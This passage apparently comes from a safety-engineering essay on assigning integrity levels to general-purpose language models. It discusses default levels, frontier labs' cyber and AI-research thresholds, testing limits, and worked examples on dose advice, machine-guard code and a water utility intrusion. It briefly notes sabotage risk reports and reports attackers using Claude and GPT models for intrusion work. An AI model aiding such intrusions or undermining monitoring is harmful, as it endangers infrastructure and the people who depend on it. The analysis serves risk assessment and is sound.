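Anthropic has tried another approach for models that automate AI research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but reported that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crosses the threshold. Doing some of the higher level's work in every case avoids the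 disputed question, and is sensible when that work is mainly analysis and takes far fewer resources than the safeguards.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities and ranks Critical above High. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

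In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary test results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 3 September, a few weeks after this provisional rating, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and increased monitoring. The company also planned to give the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a group of testers first and expand access for defensive work later.

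The outside evidence at release was mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra had a 39 percent success rate on Hard challenges, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the Elite challenges, so someone who insisted on proof could have argued for staying at High.

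Tests on simulated networks may not settle such a question either. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds these networks to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack alone. They lack active defenders and defensive tools, and setting off alerts carries no penalty. A model that succeeds there may still fail against the well-protected systems in OpenAI's definition.

OpenAI soon confirmed that Astra belonged at the higher level, but Anthropic's tests apparently never settled whether Claude Opus 4 did. Two cases are too few to show how often such precautions prove necessary.

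### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Default | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62304 | Manufacturer has assigned no class | Strictest of three classes | The manufacturer's hazard analysis |
| FIPS 199 and 200 | Any information type with a higher rating | Highest rating in the system | Removing or re-rating that information |
| European Commission draft, paragraph 12 | Broad presentation without consistent limits | High-risk | Consistent limits in all materials |
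| AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Systemic-risk obligations | Arguments that the Commission accepts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Company can't show that the model is below a threshold | One level up, then a check on the next | Tests that show the model is below it |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Company can't rule out the Critical level | Precautions for that level | Further evaluation |

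Anthropic's 2025 rule is the best starting point for a general-purpose model. It applies when evidence is missing, so a developer gains nothing by leaving a test undone. It also doesn't assign the highest tier immediately. Its weakness is that the company both sets the thresholds and judges the evidence. Paragraph 12 and the compute presumption avoid this by giving a public authority some say.

### When a high default is worth its cost

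Suppose a developer has to choose between a low and a high default for one function. Let p be the probability that the high level is the right one. Let C be the extra cost of working to the high level, including the value of any legitimate uses that it blocks. Let L be the loss that the extra work would prevent if the high level is right. The developer pays C for certain if it defaults high, and expects to lose p × L if it defaults low. It should default high when

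p × L > C

which is the same as p > C ÷ L.

If the extra work costs $50 million and the loss is $2 billion, then

50 million ÷ 2 billion = 0.025

so the high default is worth its cost if there is more than a 2.5 percent chance that the high level is right. To choose the low default, the developer must be at least 97.5 percent confident that the low level is enough. An assessor who is 95 percent sure that a model can't do something dangerous has fairly good evidence by most standards, but in this example it isn't good enough.

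The developer only needs to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. If the specialists' estimates range from 5 to 40 percent, they all lead to the same decision. If the estimates range from 0.5 to 10 percent, the decision depends on who is right, and more testing might be worthwhile.

The loss in the formula includes only what the higher level would prevent. If the extra rigor would prevent only half of the $2 billion loss, the threshold doubles to 5 percent. This matters for AI because the methods for higher integrity levels come from conventional software, and nobody has shown how much they reduce the failures of a trained model.

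The developer pays the $50 million, while most of the $2 billion loss falls on patients, customers or the public. If the developer expects to pay only $100 million of that loss, through lawsuits and lost business, its private threshold is 50 percent. A developer that considers only its own finances would then choose the low default for a function with a 40 percent chance of needing the high one. This is a good reason for a regulator or standards body to set the default, even if the developer has more information.

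A high default also gives the developer a reason to finish the analysis. Suppose p is 10 percent and working to the high level costs $50 million. If a perfect analysis could first show whether the model needs the high level, the expected cost of that work would fall to $5 million, so the analysis would be worth up to $45 million to the developer. Under a low default, a developer that pays little of the loss has no such reason and may prefer not to find out whether the high level is needed.

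### How high the default should be

With more than two levels, the same reasoning often leads to a default below the highest level. The table uses invented figures for one function. The analysts think there is a 60 percent chance that the function needs SIL 1, 30 percent that it needs SIL 2, 9 percent SIL 3 and 1 percent SIL 4. For simplicity, the loss is $2 billion whenever the default is too low, no matter by how much.

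| Default | Cost of the work | Chance that it is too low | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $5 million | 40% | $800 million | $805 million |
| SIL 2 | $20 million | 10% | $200 million | $220 million |
| SIL 3 | $50 million | 1% | $20 million | $70 million |
| SIL 4 | $300 million | 0% | $0 | $300 million |

SIL 3 is the cheapest choice overall, although the function most likely needs only SIL 1. Going on to SIL 4 would cost another $250 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. If the loss were $50 billion, SIL 4 would be the best default, because even a 1 percent chance of falling short would mean an expected loss of $500 million.

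IEC 62304 defaults to the strictest class, which makes sense because each step up costs little. Where the last step is very expensive, it will often be better to default to one or two levels below the top and check separately for evidence that the function needs a higher level.

The formula becomes unreliable when the loss is enormous. For a loss of $2 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0025 percent, and hardly anybody could claim to be that certain about a new model. Any function would then default to the top tier as soon as someone imagined a large enough disaster. The developer can limit this by counting only losses that result from a written harm path that passed the foreseeability test. For weapons and other attacks, where the harm path is plausible, a very low threshold seems right to me.

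### Cost and attention

Critics of high defaults usually start with cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the European Commission's estimate that complying with the high-risk rules adds €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain systems. If compliance costs €40,400 and there is a 1 percent chance that the high-risk category is right, the default is worth its cost if it would prevent a loss of more than about €4 million in that case. Many medical or industrial products would pass that test easily. A chatbot that a company uses to recommend novels would not, but paragraph 12 could still make it high-risk if the company describes it carelessly.

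Costs of this size mostly cover paperwork and process. The cost of real safeguards varies far more. Anthropic found ASL-3 affordable but doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. When no amount of money would be enough to reach the required level, the formula gives no useful information about C, and the developer has to restrict the use or not offer it.

A high default also takes up the time of safety specialists, who are hard to replace. Suppose a developer has 50 functions awaiting analysis and assigns all of them the high level, although only five need it. If its few specialists divide their time equally among the functions, the five dangerous ones get a tenth of the attention they could have had, so the high default can make the model less safe.

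US agencies face the same problem when a rule puts many of their systems in one category. *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a control in NIST's catalog, therefore includes an optional step for ranking systems within each impact level. A model developer could similarly rank its functions by p × L and have the specialists start with the highest-ranked. The default would still set the minimum work for every function, and the ranking would set the order. Setting a separate default for each function also helps answer the complaint that every model ends up at the top level.

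### Why defaults tend to stay

A default is supposed to be temporary, but Anthropic's has lasted through several generations of models. This is partly because evidence arrives too slowly, and partly because a developer has already paid for much of the work by the time it considers lifting the default.

Suppose that $40 million of the $50 million in the earlier example pays for building the safeguards and $10 million pays for running them for a year, and that the $2 billion loss is also an annual figure. Before the safeguards exist, the threshold is 2.5 percent. Once they are in place, dropping them saves only $10 million a year, and

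10 million ÷ 2 billion = 0.005

so the developer should keep them unless the probability falls below 0.5 percent. If new tests reduce p from 3 percent to 1 percent, the developer wouldn't have imposed the default on that evidence, but it should still keep it. A default that nobody lifts isn't always a mistake.

Keeping a default tier in place is a mistake if nobody has checked whether it is still needed. When setting the default, the developer should write down which result would lift it, who will run the test and when. If the date passes without a clear result, the developer can either pay for a better test or accept the default as the assigned level and stop calling it temporary. Either choice is better than leaving the matter open, which would let the next model inherit the same safeguards without anyone remembering why.

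Because a model may be replaced before a study of it is finished, the developer should also choose evidence that will apply to later models. A laboratory trial of one model will provide little evidence about its successor, but a study of how models' scores on a standard test relate to how much they help novices could be useful for several generations, as long as the relationship holds.

Defaults can also be too easy to drop. Anthropic rewrote its rule before reaching the levels it expected to be unable to meet. It explained its reasons publicly, and its new policy may well be more realistic. Still, a company that can change its own default can do so just when the default starts to constrain it. I would trust a rule more if someone outside the company had to approve any relaxation, particularly for functions where the public bears most of the loss.

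### Withholding a level and restricting the use

A developer that can't finish the analysis can also decline to assign any level and tell customers that the model isn't suitable for safety functions, much as the manufacturer in Reeve's example excluded its sensor's digital communications from safety-related use. The hospital could still use the model to draft letters, and the chemical plant could use it to summarize meetings. To use the model in a safety function, either would have to wait for the evidence or protect the function by other means.

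When nobody has a basis for estimating p, assigning no level is more honest than assigning a default. Buyers will take even a provisional level to mean that somebody has worked out how much work the risk requires. A model labeled "SIL 2 by default" might reassure a buyer who doesn't know that the analysts left half the table blank.

Restricting a use also means losing its benefits. In the two-level example with p at 10 percent, the low default has an expected loss of $200 million and the high default costs $50 million. If the function is worth only $20 million a year to the developer and its users together, blocking it for a year costs less than either default. If it is worth $500 million a year, because it helps people with medical emergencies at night, blocking it does more harm than either default. A developer that counts only its own lost revenue will block too many uses of this kind.

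Staged access falls between blocking a use and allowing it. OpenAI's testers could use Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities before the general public could, and Anthropic's vetted customers could work without some of the filters. Restricting access to a small group of known users limits the exposure, and their use of the model provides evidence for the missing parts of the analysis. That evidence is biased, though, because people who pass a company's checks may behave better than those who don't.

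These restrictions work only where the developer can enforce them, so they don't work for models with downloadable weights. In a public chat assistant, the developer would need a filter to block questions about medicines, and that filter would need its own integrity level. But the filter has a defined job and a known place in the product, so the developer has a much better chance of finishing a hazard analysis for the filter than for the model.

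## Checking whether the assigned level can be met

A developer that has settled on SIL 3 for a function, by analysis or by default, still has to find out what SIL 3 requires. A level is meaningful only if it specifies techniques to use and evidence to produce. Otherwise, a buyer who sees "SIL 3" on a data sheet learns how dangerous a failure would be, but not how well anyone has guarded against it. IEC 61508 has long lists of techniques for conventional software, but nobody yet knows how to apply many of them to a language model's weights.

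### How IEC 61508 turns a level into work

Part 3 of the standard has a table for each stage of software development, such as writing requirements, designing the architecture, testing and making changes. Each row is a technique, each column is a SIL, and the entries range from "highly recommended" to "not recommended". Developers can satisfy the same SIL with different combinations of measures, as Adler and Klaes (2022) explain in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*.

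Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, shows how the work grows with each level. At SIL 1, the second edition highly recommends tests that enter every subroutine. It adds tests that run every statement at SIL 2, tests that take every branch at SIL 3, and tests that show each condition in a decision can change the result by itself at SIL 4.

The architecture table lists artificial intelligence as "not recommended" from SIL 2 up. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats this as a general rule against AI at those levels, because AI may make software less predictable, harder to understand and harder to verify. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, apply the entry only to AI that corrects faults in a control system, which excludes a model that does the system's main job. Their reading fits the text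 better, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the reasons behind the entry apply at least as strongly to a model that performs the safety function itself.

### Techniques that don't carry over to weights

ISO and the IEC went through these tables row by row in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduced unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report distinguishes the code libraries that run a neural network, which are the same for every use, from the trained model. The libraries are ordinary code, so the usual techniques work on them.

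| Technique | Applied to a trained model |
|---|---|
| Tracing safety requirements into the software | Sometimes difficult, because the requirement itself is hard to define |
| Coding standards | Very difficult |
| Code inspection and other static analysis | Harder than for ordinary code, and less informative |
| Structural coverage | Possible for the code that describes the model, but it reveals less, and covering the range of inputs is hard |
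| Formal proof | Possible for portions, hardly for a whole application |
| Black-box and statistical testing | Applicable |
| Retesting after changes, version control | Applicable |

Structural coverage means little for neural networks because they typically have no branching statements. A single test can run nearly every line of the code that multiplies the weights, and testers would learn almost nothing about how the model will handle the next input.

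Tracing requirements fails for a different reason, which is that nobody can identify the weights in a language model that implement a given requirement. In a conventional controller, an engineer can trace "shut down above the set pressure" to particular lines of code and review them. Some requirements are also hard to define. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians, which requires someone to define every kind of pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair. Even with a good definition, the developer of a language model can trace "never omit an allergy" only as far as the training examples and tests.

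Most of the techniques that carry over examine the model from outside or maintain its records. A developer can therefore do much useful work and still lack the knowledge of the model's internal workings that Bloomfield and Rushby consider necessary for very high confidence.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 also has a scheme for deciding when the existing standards are enough. It combines the AI's role (its usage level) with how well engineers can assure it (its technology class). The table's examples apply the usage levels to a language model at the chemical plant.

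| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act on its decisions automatically | Triggers the reactor's shutdown |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | Diagnoses faulty pressure sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Writes the shutdown controller's code |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that can't | Writes code for a display that informs operators |
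| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | Advises operators, which changes how often the plant needs the shutdown |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect | Summarizes meetings on an office computer |

**Class I** covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. For **Class II**, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For **Class III**, they can't identify such methods. According to TR 5469, there is no known adequate set of methods for Class III at any usage level from A1 to C, which leaves only level D. TR 5469 also rules out models that keep learning in service, except at level D.

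TR 5469's two worked examples are both Class II. One is a neural network that interprets camera images in a car. The other is a warehouse robot's network that estimates the distance to objects, with conventional software that stops the robot if one is too close. Engineers can check the estimated distances against the real ones, pixel by pixel, but no comparable measure exists for most of what a language model writes.

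A large language model therefore seems to belong in Class III when safety depends on its open-ended text. But the class depends on which properties the application needs, so the same model could fall into Class II in a narrower role. If a hospital uses it only to mark which of 200 listed allergies appear in a record, testers can define the right answer, and a developer could try to argue for Class II. The libraries that run the model could be Class I in either case. A model with no stated use has to start in Class III, because nobody has yet chosen the properties it must satisfy.

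This rules out even some advisory roles. If a Class III model advises the plant's operators and its advice can affect how often the shutdown must act, the model is at level C, and TR 5469 has no adequate method for this case. The plant would have to narrow the task or find a way to separate the advice from the safety function.

### The third edition and its unfinished companion

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. Under the IEC's draft scope for Part 1, the standard applies to Class I software and, in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, to Class II software. The draft doesn't extend the standard to Class III software, though according to a note, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs it. The processor running a language model could therefore support a SIL even if the standard gave the model itself no way to achieve one.

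Part 3 is less clear, because one version of its draft scope mentions all three classes in a sentence too garbled to show whether Classes II and III are included. The AI requirements in the IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 only refer to outside guidance, so the draft has no new technique table for trained models.

The outside guidance isn't finished. ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is to have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples in that order. The project for Part 1 dates from May 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, the guidance will also cover conventional safety functions that keep an AI system safe, and this material may prove more useful for language models than the rest.

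Voting on the third edition has closed, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the publication date. The third edition applies to developers of Class II components only together with TS 22440, so if TS 22440 is published later, they will have to wait for it before they can apply the standard.

### Does AI need levels of its own?

Braband and Schäbe argue that the required SIL is the same whether the control system contains a relay, a program or a neural network, because a hazard analysis treats the system as a black box. The assessment does change for an AI model. They propose treating the model's mistakes as random failures and giving the model part of the function's failure budget.

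For a SIL 1 function that may fail on one demand in ten, they give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the model. The model's share has to cover α, the probability of a dangerous misclassification, and an allowance of 2γ for the chance that the data misled the analysts about the model's parameters:

α + 2γ = 0.05

They satisfy this with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. Their limit for SIL 4 is one failure in 10,000 demands. At that limit, the same split would give α = 0.000025 and γ = 0.0000125, so the analysts would need nearly 99.999 percent confidence in each parameter.

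Braband and Schäbe's example sorts objects into two groups using one measurement, whose values follow bell curves of known form, and they admit that even this takes complicated mathematics. A language model's inputs have no known distribution, and an attacker can change them at will.

Adler and Klaes doubt that the SIL approach can work for machine learning. A standards committee could write new tables of AI techniques for each SIL, and those techniques should be as effective as the ones in the existing tables. But the standards don't state how effective the existing techniques are against software faults, so nobody can make the comparison. Adler and Klaes also point out that in 2022, models for common classification tasks typically had error rates between one in 10 and one in 1,000. SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Models have improved since, but a better average score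 doesn't establish a failure rate for a particular safety function.

They recommend writing an assurance case, here much the same as a safety case, for each product. For an infrared camera that has to detect workers near a machine, the manufacturer would have to state in the argument that a worker's body heat is visible through clothing, and might then restrict what workers wear. Writing out the argument exposes assumptions that a fixed list of techniques would miss. It also requires an assessor who can judge each argument, whereas anyone can check whether a developer followed a list.

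*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet, Groves and Joyce, 2023) keeps the levels but also accounts for the difficulty of the task. Analysts first use a conventional hazard analysis to determine the required rigor. They then rate the task's complexity by how varied its inputs are and how loosely the right output is defined, and combine this with the required rigor to get an "AI-SIL" that guides the choice of techniques. Reading one warning light with a fixed camera would get a lower AI-SIL than summarizing free-text medical records, even if a mistake in either task could kill someone.

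This seems to be an improvement for comparing narrow AI components, because it directs more work to harder tasks. For a general-purpose model, though, the complexity rating would be at or near the maximum until somebody writes an assumed context. A higher AI-SIL also helps only if it leads to techniques that work, so Adler and Klaes's problem of measuring effectiveness remains.

The international standards have since taken a different approach. TR 5469 and the drafts of IEC 61508 leave the required level unchanged and sort the technology into classes. This is consistent with Braband and Schäbe's view of how to set a level, but the classes include some AI for which nobody can yet show that the level has been reached.

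### How much testing each level would take

A developer that can't examine a model's internals might hope to compensate with tests. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) takes a similar approach, using integrity levels as a rough guide to the failure rates AI designers should aim for, though it acknowledges that this does the standards a disservice.

A developer can use the 3/n bound to calculate how many failure-free results each SIL would need at 95 percent confidence. The table uses the highest failure rate in each band, and the lowest would require ten times as many results.

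| Level | Clean demands, if demands are rare | Failure-free hours, if the function works continuously | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 13 days |
| SIL 2 | 300 | 3 million | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34 years |

Braband and Schäbe also give 300 million hours for SIL 4. For SIL 1, they give 3 million hours, which corresponds to the strict end of the band. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures would need 3 billion hours.

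In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli found that checking such extreme targets would take an impractical amount of testing. They found that neither models of how software improves as developers fix it nor running several separately written versions removed the problem. Multiple versions help enough only if they fail independently, which experiments can't establish at such low failure rates.

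Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) argues that combining tests with evidence from good engineering practice raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to reach the most extreme targets. It concludes that they have to design around this limit.

The reactor's shutdown function, which falls under the column for rare demands, may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, so it needs about 6,000 tests without a failure. This looks much easier, especially for a model that can answer 30,000 prompts in an afternoon, but the plant sees an overpressure only once in ten years. Almost all of the tests would therefore have to be simulations, and the result would be only as good as the simulator.

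To be likely to pass, a model must also be much more reliable than the target. A model that fails on exactly one demand in 2,000 has only a 5 percent chance of completing 6,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need to fail on about one demand in 117,000, a rate 58 times lower than the target. A model that errs once in 1,000 cases, the best of Adler and Klaes's typical rates, would fail six times on average.

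Experience in service has similar limits. A popular model could accumulate 300 million hours of use quickly, but Braband and Schäbe would count those hours only if the copies ran in similar environments, so hours in a hospital provide very little evidence for use in a chemical plant. The developer must also keep the model unchanged while the hours accumulate. For SIL 3, that would take 1,000 copies 3.4 years, far longer than most versions last.

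Testing may still show that a narrow function meets the failure-rate target for SIL 1, and perhaps SIL 2, if the model is stable, the test cases are realistic and there is a reliable way to recognize a wrong answer. The developer would also have to meet the standard's other requirements before claiming either level.

### When nobody can show the required level

**Restricting the use** can change the model's class or usage level, as well as keep it away from dangerous functions. Narrowing the task from writing a summary to ticking allergies on a list may move the model from Class III to Class II, and separating it from the safety function may move it to usage level D. But the developer then has to prevent the wider use.

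**Moving the safety function to a conventional component** is usually the best choice when possible. Braband and Schäbe recommend a simple system, built to the required SIL, that checks all the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks them when necessary. For the reactor, this check needs little more than a pressure limit. But people often choose AI because nobody can write a simple rule for the task. A conventional program can compare a prescription with a list of allergies, but it can't tell whether advice about a stomach ache has missed appendicitis.

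Simple protection also reduces performance. Adler and Klaes compare a mobile robot that makes an emergency stop with one that steers around a person. The robot that stops is easier to assure, but it will keep halting in a busy warehouse.

**Accepting a lower level** means running the function with less assurance than the hazard analysis calls for. Suppose the plant used a component that supports only SIL 1 for its SIL 3 shutdown. At worst the component would fail on one demand in ten, and with 0.1 overpressures a year,

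0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one unprotected overpressure in a century. The company and its regulator agreed to tolerate one in 20,000 years, so the risk could be 200 times too high. No record-keeping makes that acceptable. Where the shortfall is smaller and the benefit is large, the operator should record the required level, the level that the evidence supports, who accepted the difference and when they will review it. The operator can't claim that the function meets the required level, and people exposed to the risk should have some say in whether to accept it.

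### Publishing a level that nobody can demonstrate

Suppose the analysis gives SIL 3 for a function that only a language model can perform, and nobody knows how to show that the model meets SIL 3. The developer then has to decide whether to publish the result of the analysis.

The main reason to publish a required level that can't be met is that it describes the danger, which is no smaller when the technology is hard to assess. TR 5469 likewise states that the safety a system needs doesn't depend on whether it uses AI. If developers published only levels they could meet, they would have an incentive to lower their hazard ratings until they reached one. Publishing the gap between the required and achievable levels also shows researchers what is missing and lets integrators plan other protection.

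IEC 61508 lets developers of conventional software claim a failure rate that they can't measure, but those developers have met a detailed list of requirements that engineers have used for decades. It is fair to demand more of a model developer who has no accepted list to meet, because claiming a SIL would mean relying on the standard's reputation without doing the work behind it.

Buyers may read "SIL 3 required" as a claim that the model has achieved SIL 3. If every product fails the requirement, regulators may grant exceptions to all of them, and developers will then come to treat the level as a formality.

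The case for publishing the required level seems stronger, provided that the developer always prints the demonstrated capability beside it. For the reactor, an accurate entry would read "required: SIL 3; demonstrated capability: none" and then name the conventional shutdown system that the plant must install before using the model.

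## One model taken through the procedure

Suppose a developer hosts a general-purpose model that handles a billion conversations a day, some in the developer's own chat assistant and some in other companies' products. The model, its error rates and its risk targets are invented, and the figures are round to keep the arithmetic simple.

The developer has collected candidate uses, written a harm path for each and kept three that pass its foreseeability test:

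- a lay person asks the assistant how much of a medicine to take;
- an engineer has the model write code for the guard on a factory machine;
- an attacker uses the model to break into a water utility.

The developer can calculate a level for the medicine question, but it has to leave the level for the machine guard to another company and use a default level for the attack. A real model would have many more cases than these three.

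### A medicine dose: harm across all users

| Input | Assumed value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations that ask for a dose | 0.1% | 1 million a day |
| Answers with a dangerous error | 1 in 10,000 | 100 a day |
| Dangerous errors that cause serious harm | 1% | 1 a day, or 365 a year |

The share is realistic, since questions about medication safety account for up to about 0.14 percent of conversations, based on the Rutgers and Copilot figures. The other two rates are guesses.

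The developer and its regulator will tolerate one serious harm a year. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, defines the risk reduction factor as the initial risk divided by the tolerable risk, so

365 ÷ 1 = 365

SIL 2 covers factors from 100 to 1,000 in *iec 61508 development*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture slides, so the result is SIL 2.

The 365 harms already reflect how often the model gets doses right, so the reduction has to come from something new. The developer could add a function that stops dangerous answers before users see them and misses at most one in 365, or retrain the model until only about one answer in 3.65 million is dangerous.

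Strictly, the hourly bands apply here, because this function would face 100 demands a day. One serious harm a year is about 0.0001 an hour, more than ten times the highest rate SIL 1 allows. SIL 2 is useful only as a measure of how much better the protection has to be.

### A medicine dose: risk to one person

Someone who asks about doses ten times a year has a yearly risk of

10 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

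or 1 in 100,000. Against a target of one in a million, the required reduction is 10, at the very bottom of SIL 1. When a value falls on the border between two levels, Lundteigen takes the stricter one. The same caution favors SIL 1 over no level at all.

Some users ask far more often. A woman who manages her father's medicines and asks twice a week exposes him to about ten times that risk. His risk would need to be reduced by a factor of about 100, which is on the border of SIL 2.

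The total risk across all users requires a higher level than the average individual's risk because there are so many users. If each user asks ten questions a year, 365 million questions come from 36.5 million people. If each person's annual risk were one in a million, there would still be 36.5 serious harms a year. That is more than ten times the tolerable total, so aggregate exposure raises the level from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The developer has to calculate this excess after the SIL 1 reduction. If it added two levels because the 365 harms a year before that reduction are more than 100 times the tolerable total, it would count the same factor of ten twice and arrive at SIL 3.

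### How sensitive the level is to the error rate

| Dangerous errors | Serious harms a year | Level from the total | Level from one person's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 | SIL 3 | SIL 2, on the border |
| 1 in 10,000 | 365 | SIL 2 | SIL 1, on the border |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36.5 | SIL 1 | None |
| 1 in a million | 3.65 | None | None |

A tenfold change in the error rate, the share of dose questions, the chance of harm or the target moves the aggregate result by one level, because the calculation only multiplies and divides. A smaller change can also be enough, since the total leaves the SIL 2 band if the error rate rises above one in 3,650 or falls below one in 36,500.

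Published tests don't establish the rate this precisely. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* rated 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes. It classed 28 as unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them as major. Those six are 2 percent of the answers, which is 200 times the assumed rate of one in 10,000. At 2 percent, the model would cause 73,000 serious harms a year and the function would need SIL 4. The questions also covered topics such as devices and lifestyle, so 2 percent is not a rate of dose errors. But the developer shouldn't rely on the assumed rate until it has tested the model on dose questions.

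Small tests with good results don't help much either. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, describes a test of 25 patient questions about hemorrhoids in which no model gave directly harmful advice. By the rule of three, 25 answers from one model without directly harmful advice are compatible with a rate of such advice of up to about 12 percent. The review also cites an experiment in which emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts raised the rate of dangerous medical misinformation from 6.2 percent to up to 37.5 percent. If a frightened parent's wording had a similar effect on dose errors, the example's total would rise to about 2,200 harms a year, which is SIL 3.

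People also get wrong answers from other people. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, 9.8 percent of human experts' answers were potentially harmful or misleading, compared with about 2.7 percent of chatbots' answers. This is a reason to hesitate before blocking dose questions, but it doesn't lower the safety integrity level.

The developer would need 30,000 answers without a failure to support the assumed failure rate, and about 11 million to show that a retrained model had reached a rate of one in 3.65 million. The assistant receives 11 million dose questions in eleven days, but it would be hard to find people with enough clinical knowledge to check the answers.

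### The automotive and aviation results

In the automotive table, a wrong dose rates S3 because it can kill. If the developer treats the dose-answering function as the item, every use of that function is a dose question, so exposure is E4. The level then depends on controllability.

| Share of users who can avoid the harm | Rating | Level |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% | C1 | ASIL B |
| 90% to 99% | C2 | ASIL C |
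| Fewer than 90% | C3 | ASIL D |

Without evidence that users notice wrong doses, the developer should choose C3 and ASIL D. The low rate of serious harm, 1 percent of dangerous errors, doesn't justify C1, because it includes luck, such as a patient whose body tolerates the overdose. Controllability covers only what people can do to avoid the harm. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark built from 3,000 automotive cases, identifies controllability as one of two major bottlenecks for AI models that carry out hazard analyses.

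The choice of item matters as much as the controllability rating. If the item is the whole assistant, exposure falls to E2 because dose questions make up only 0.1 percent of its use. Even a controllability rating of C3 then gives only ASIL B.

Aviation classes serious or fatal injury to a few people as a hazardous failure condition, which gives level B. If the developer thinks one bad update could kill many users at once, the condition becomes catastrophic and the level is A. Neither the automotive nor the aviation method uses the model's error rate, so cutting that rate tenfold wouldn't change either result.

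All three results are analogies, because a SIL belongs to a safety function that protects against the hazards of particular equipment, and the other two schemes were written for vehicles and aircraft. The results also differ in strictness. SIL 2 is the second-lowest of four levels, while ASIL D is the highest in its scheme, partly because only the IEC-style calculation accounts for how rarely the model errs and how rarely an error hurts someone.

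### Safeguards for the dose question

The developer could add an output filter and a second model as a checker. Each earns a factor of ten at most, so even if their misses were unrelated,

365 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3.65

serious harms a year would remain, still above the target. Since models tend to share mistakes, the true figure would probably be higher.

In a better design, ordinary software collects the patient's age and weight and then quotes the official leaflet. Engineers could build that software to SIL 2 with established methods. But something still has to recognize that a user is asking about a dose, and if the model does this, it becomes part of the safety function. The developer would then have to show that the model's recognition lets through at most one in 365 of the answers that would have been dangerous.

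### Code for a machine guard

The factory machine is a press that must stop when someone opens its gate. The company that builds the press is the integrator, and it sets the level through its own hazard analysis. According to Lundteigen, it can use either of two machinery standards, IEC 62061 or ISO 13849. The analysis depends on how badly the press can injure someone and how often workers reach inside, not on the model's billion daily conversations.

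Suppose the integrator arrives at SIL 2. The model is a T3 development tool because its output becomes part of the controller's code. Lundteigen lists certified tools and translators as highly recommended at every SIL, and the model has no certificate. The integrator therefore has to verify the code itself.

Conventional engineering software can do part of this. ABB sells a safety controller with a library of functions suitable for safety use. Lundteigen explains that the controller's programming software can warn an engineer who breaks a rule for the chosen SIL, or refuse to load the program. The integrator could let the model arrange functions from such a library and have the programming software check the result.

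Those checks wouldn't catch a misread requirement. If the model reverses the logic, so that the press stops when the gate closes, the program may still satisfy every language rule. The integrator needs a test that someone wrote from the original requirement without the model's help, followed by a trial on the press.

### An intrusion into a water utility

This use is clearly foreseeable, because attackers have already tried it with commercial models. Dragos, an industrial security company, reports in *AI in the Breach* that an intruder compromised the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. The intruder used Claude and GPT models for much of the technical work, and tried and failed to reach the control systems. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) records the same case. Jones's *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using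 key industrial devices* (2026) reports that Claude could help attackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use.

Its frequency is harder to estimate. Investigators found the Monterrey attempt, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Past attacks are also a poor guide to future ones. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) describes a series of attacks on US water utilities, suspected to be the work of Iran-linked groups, that an average of earlier years might not have predicted.

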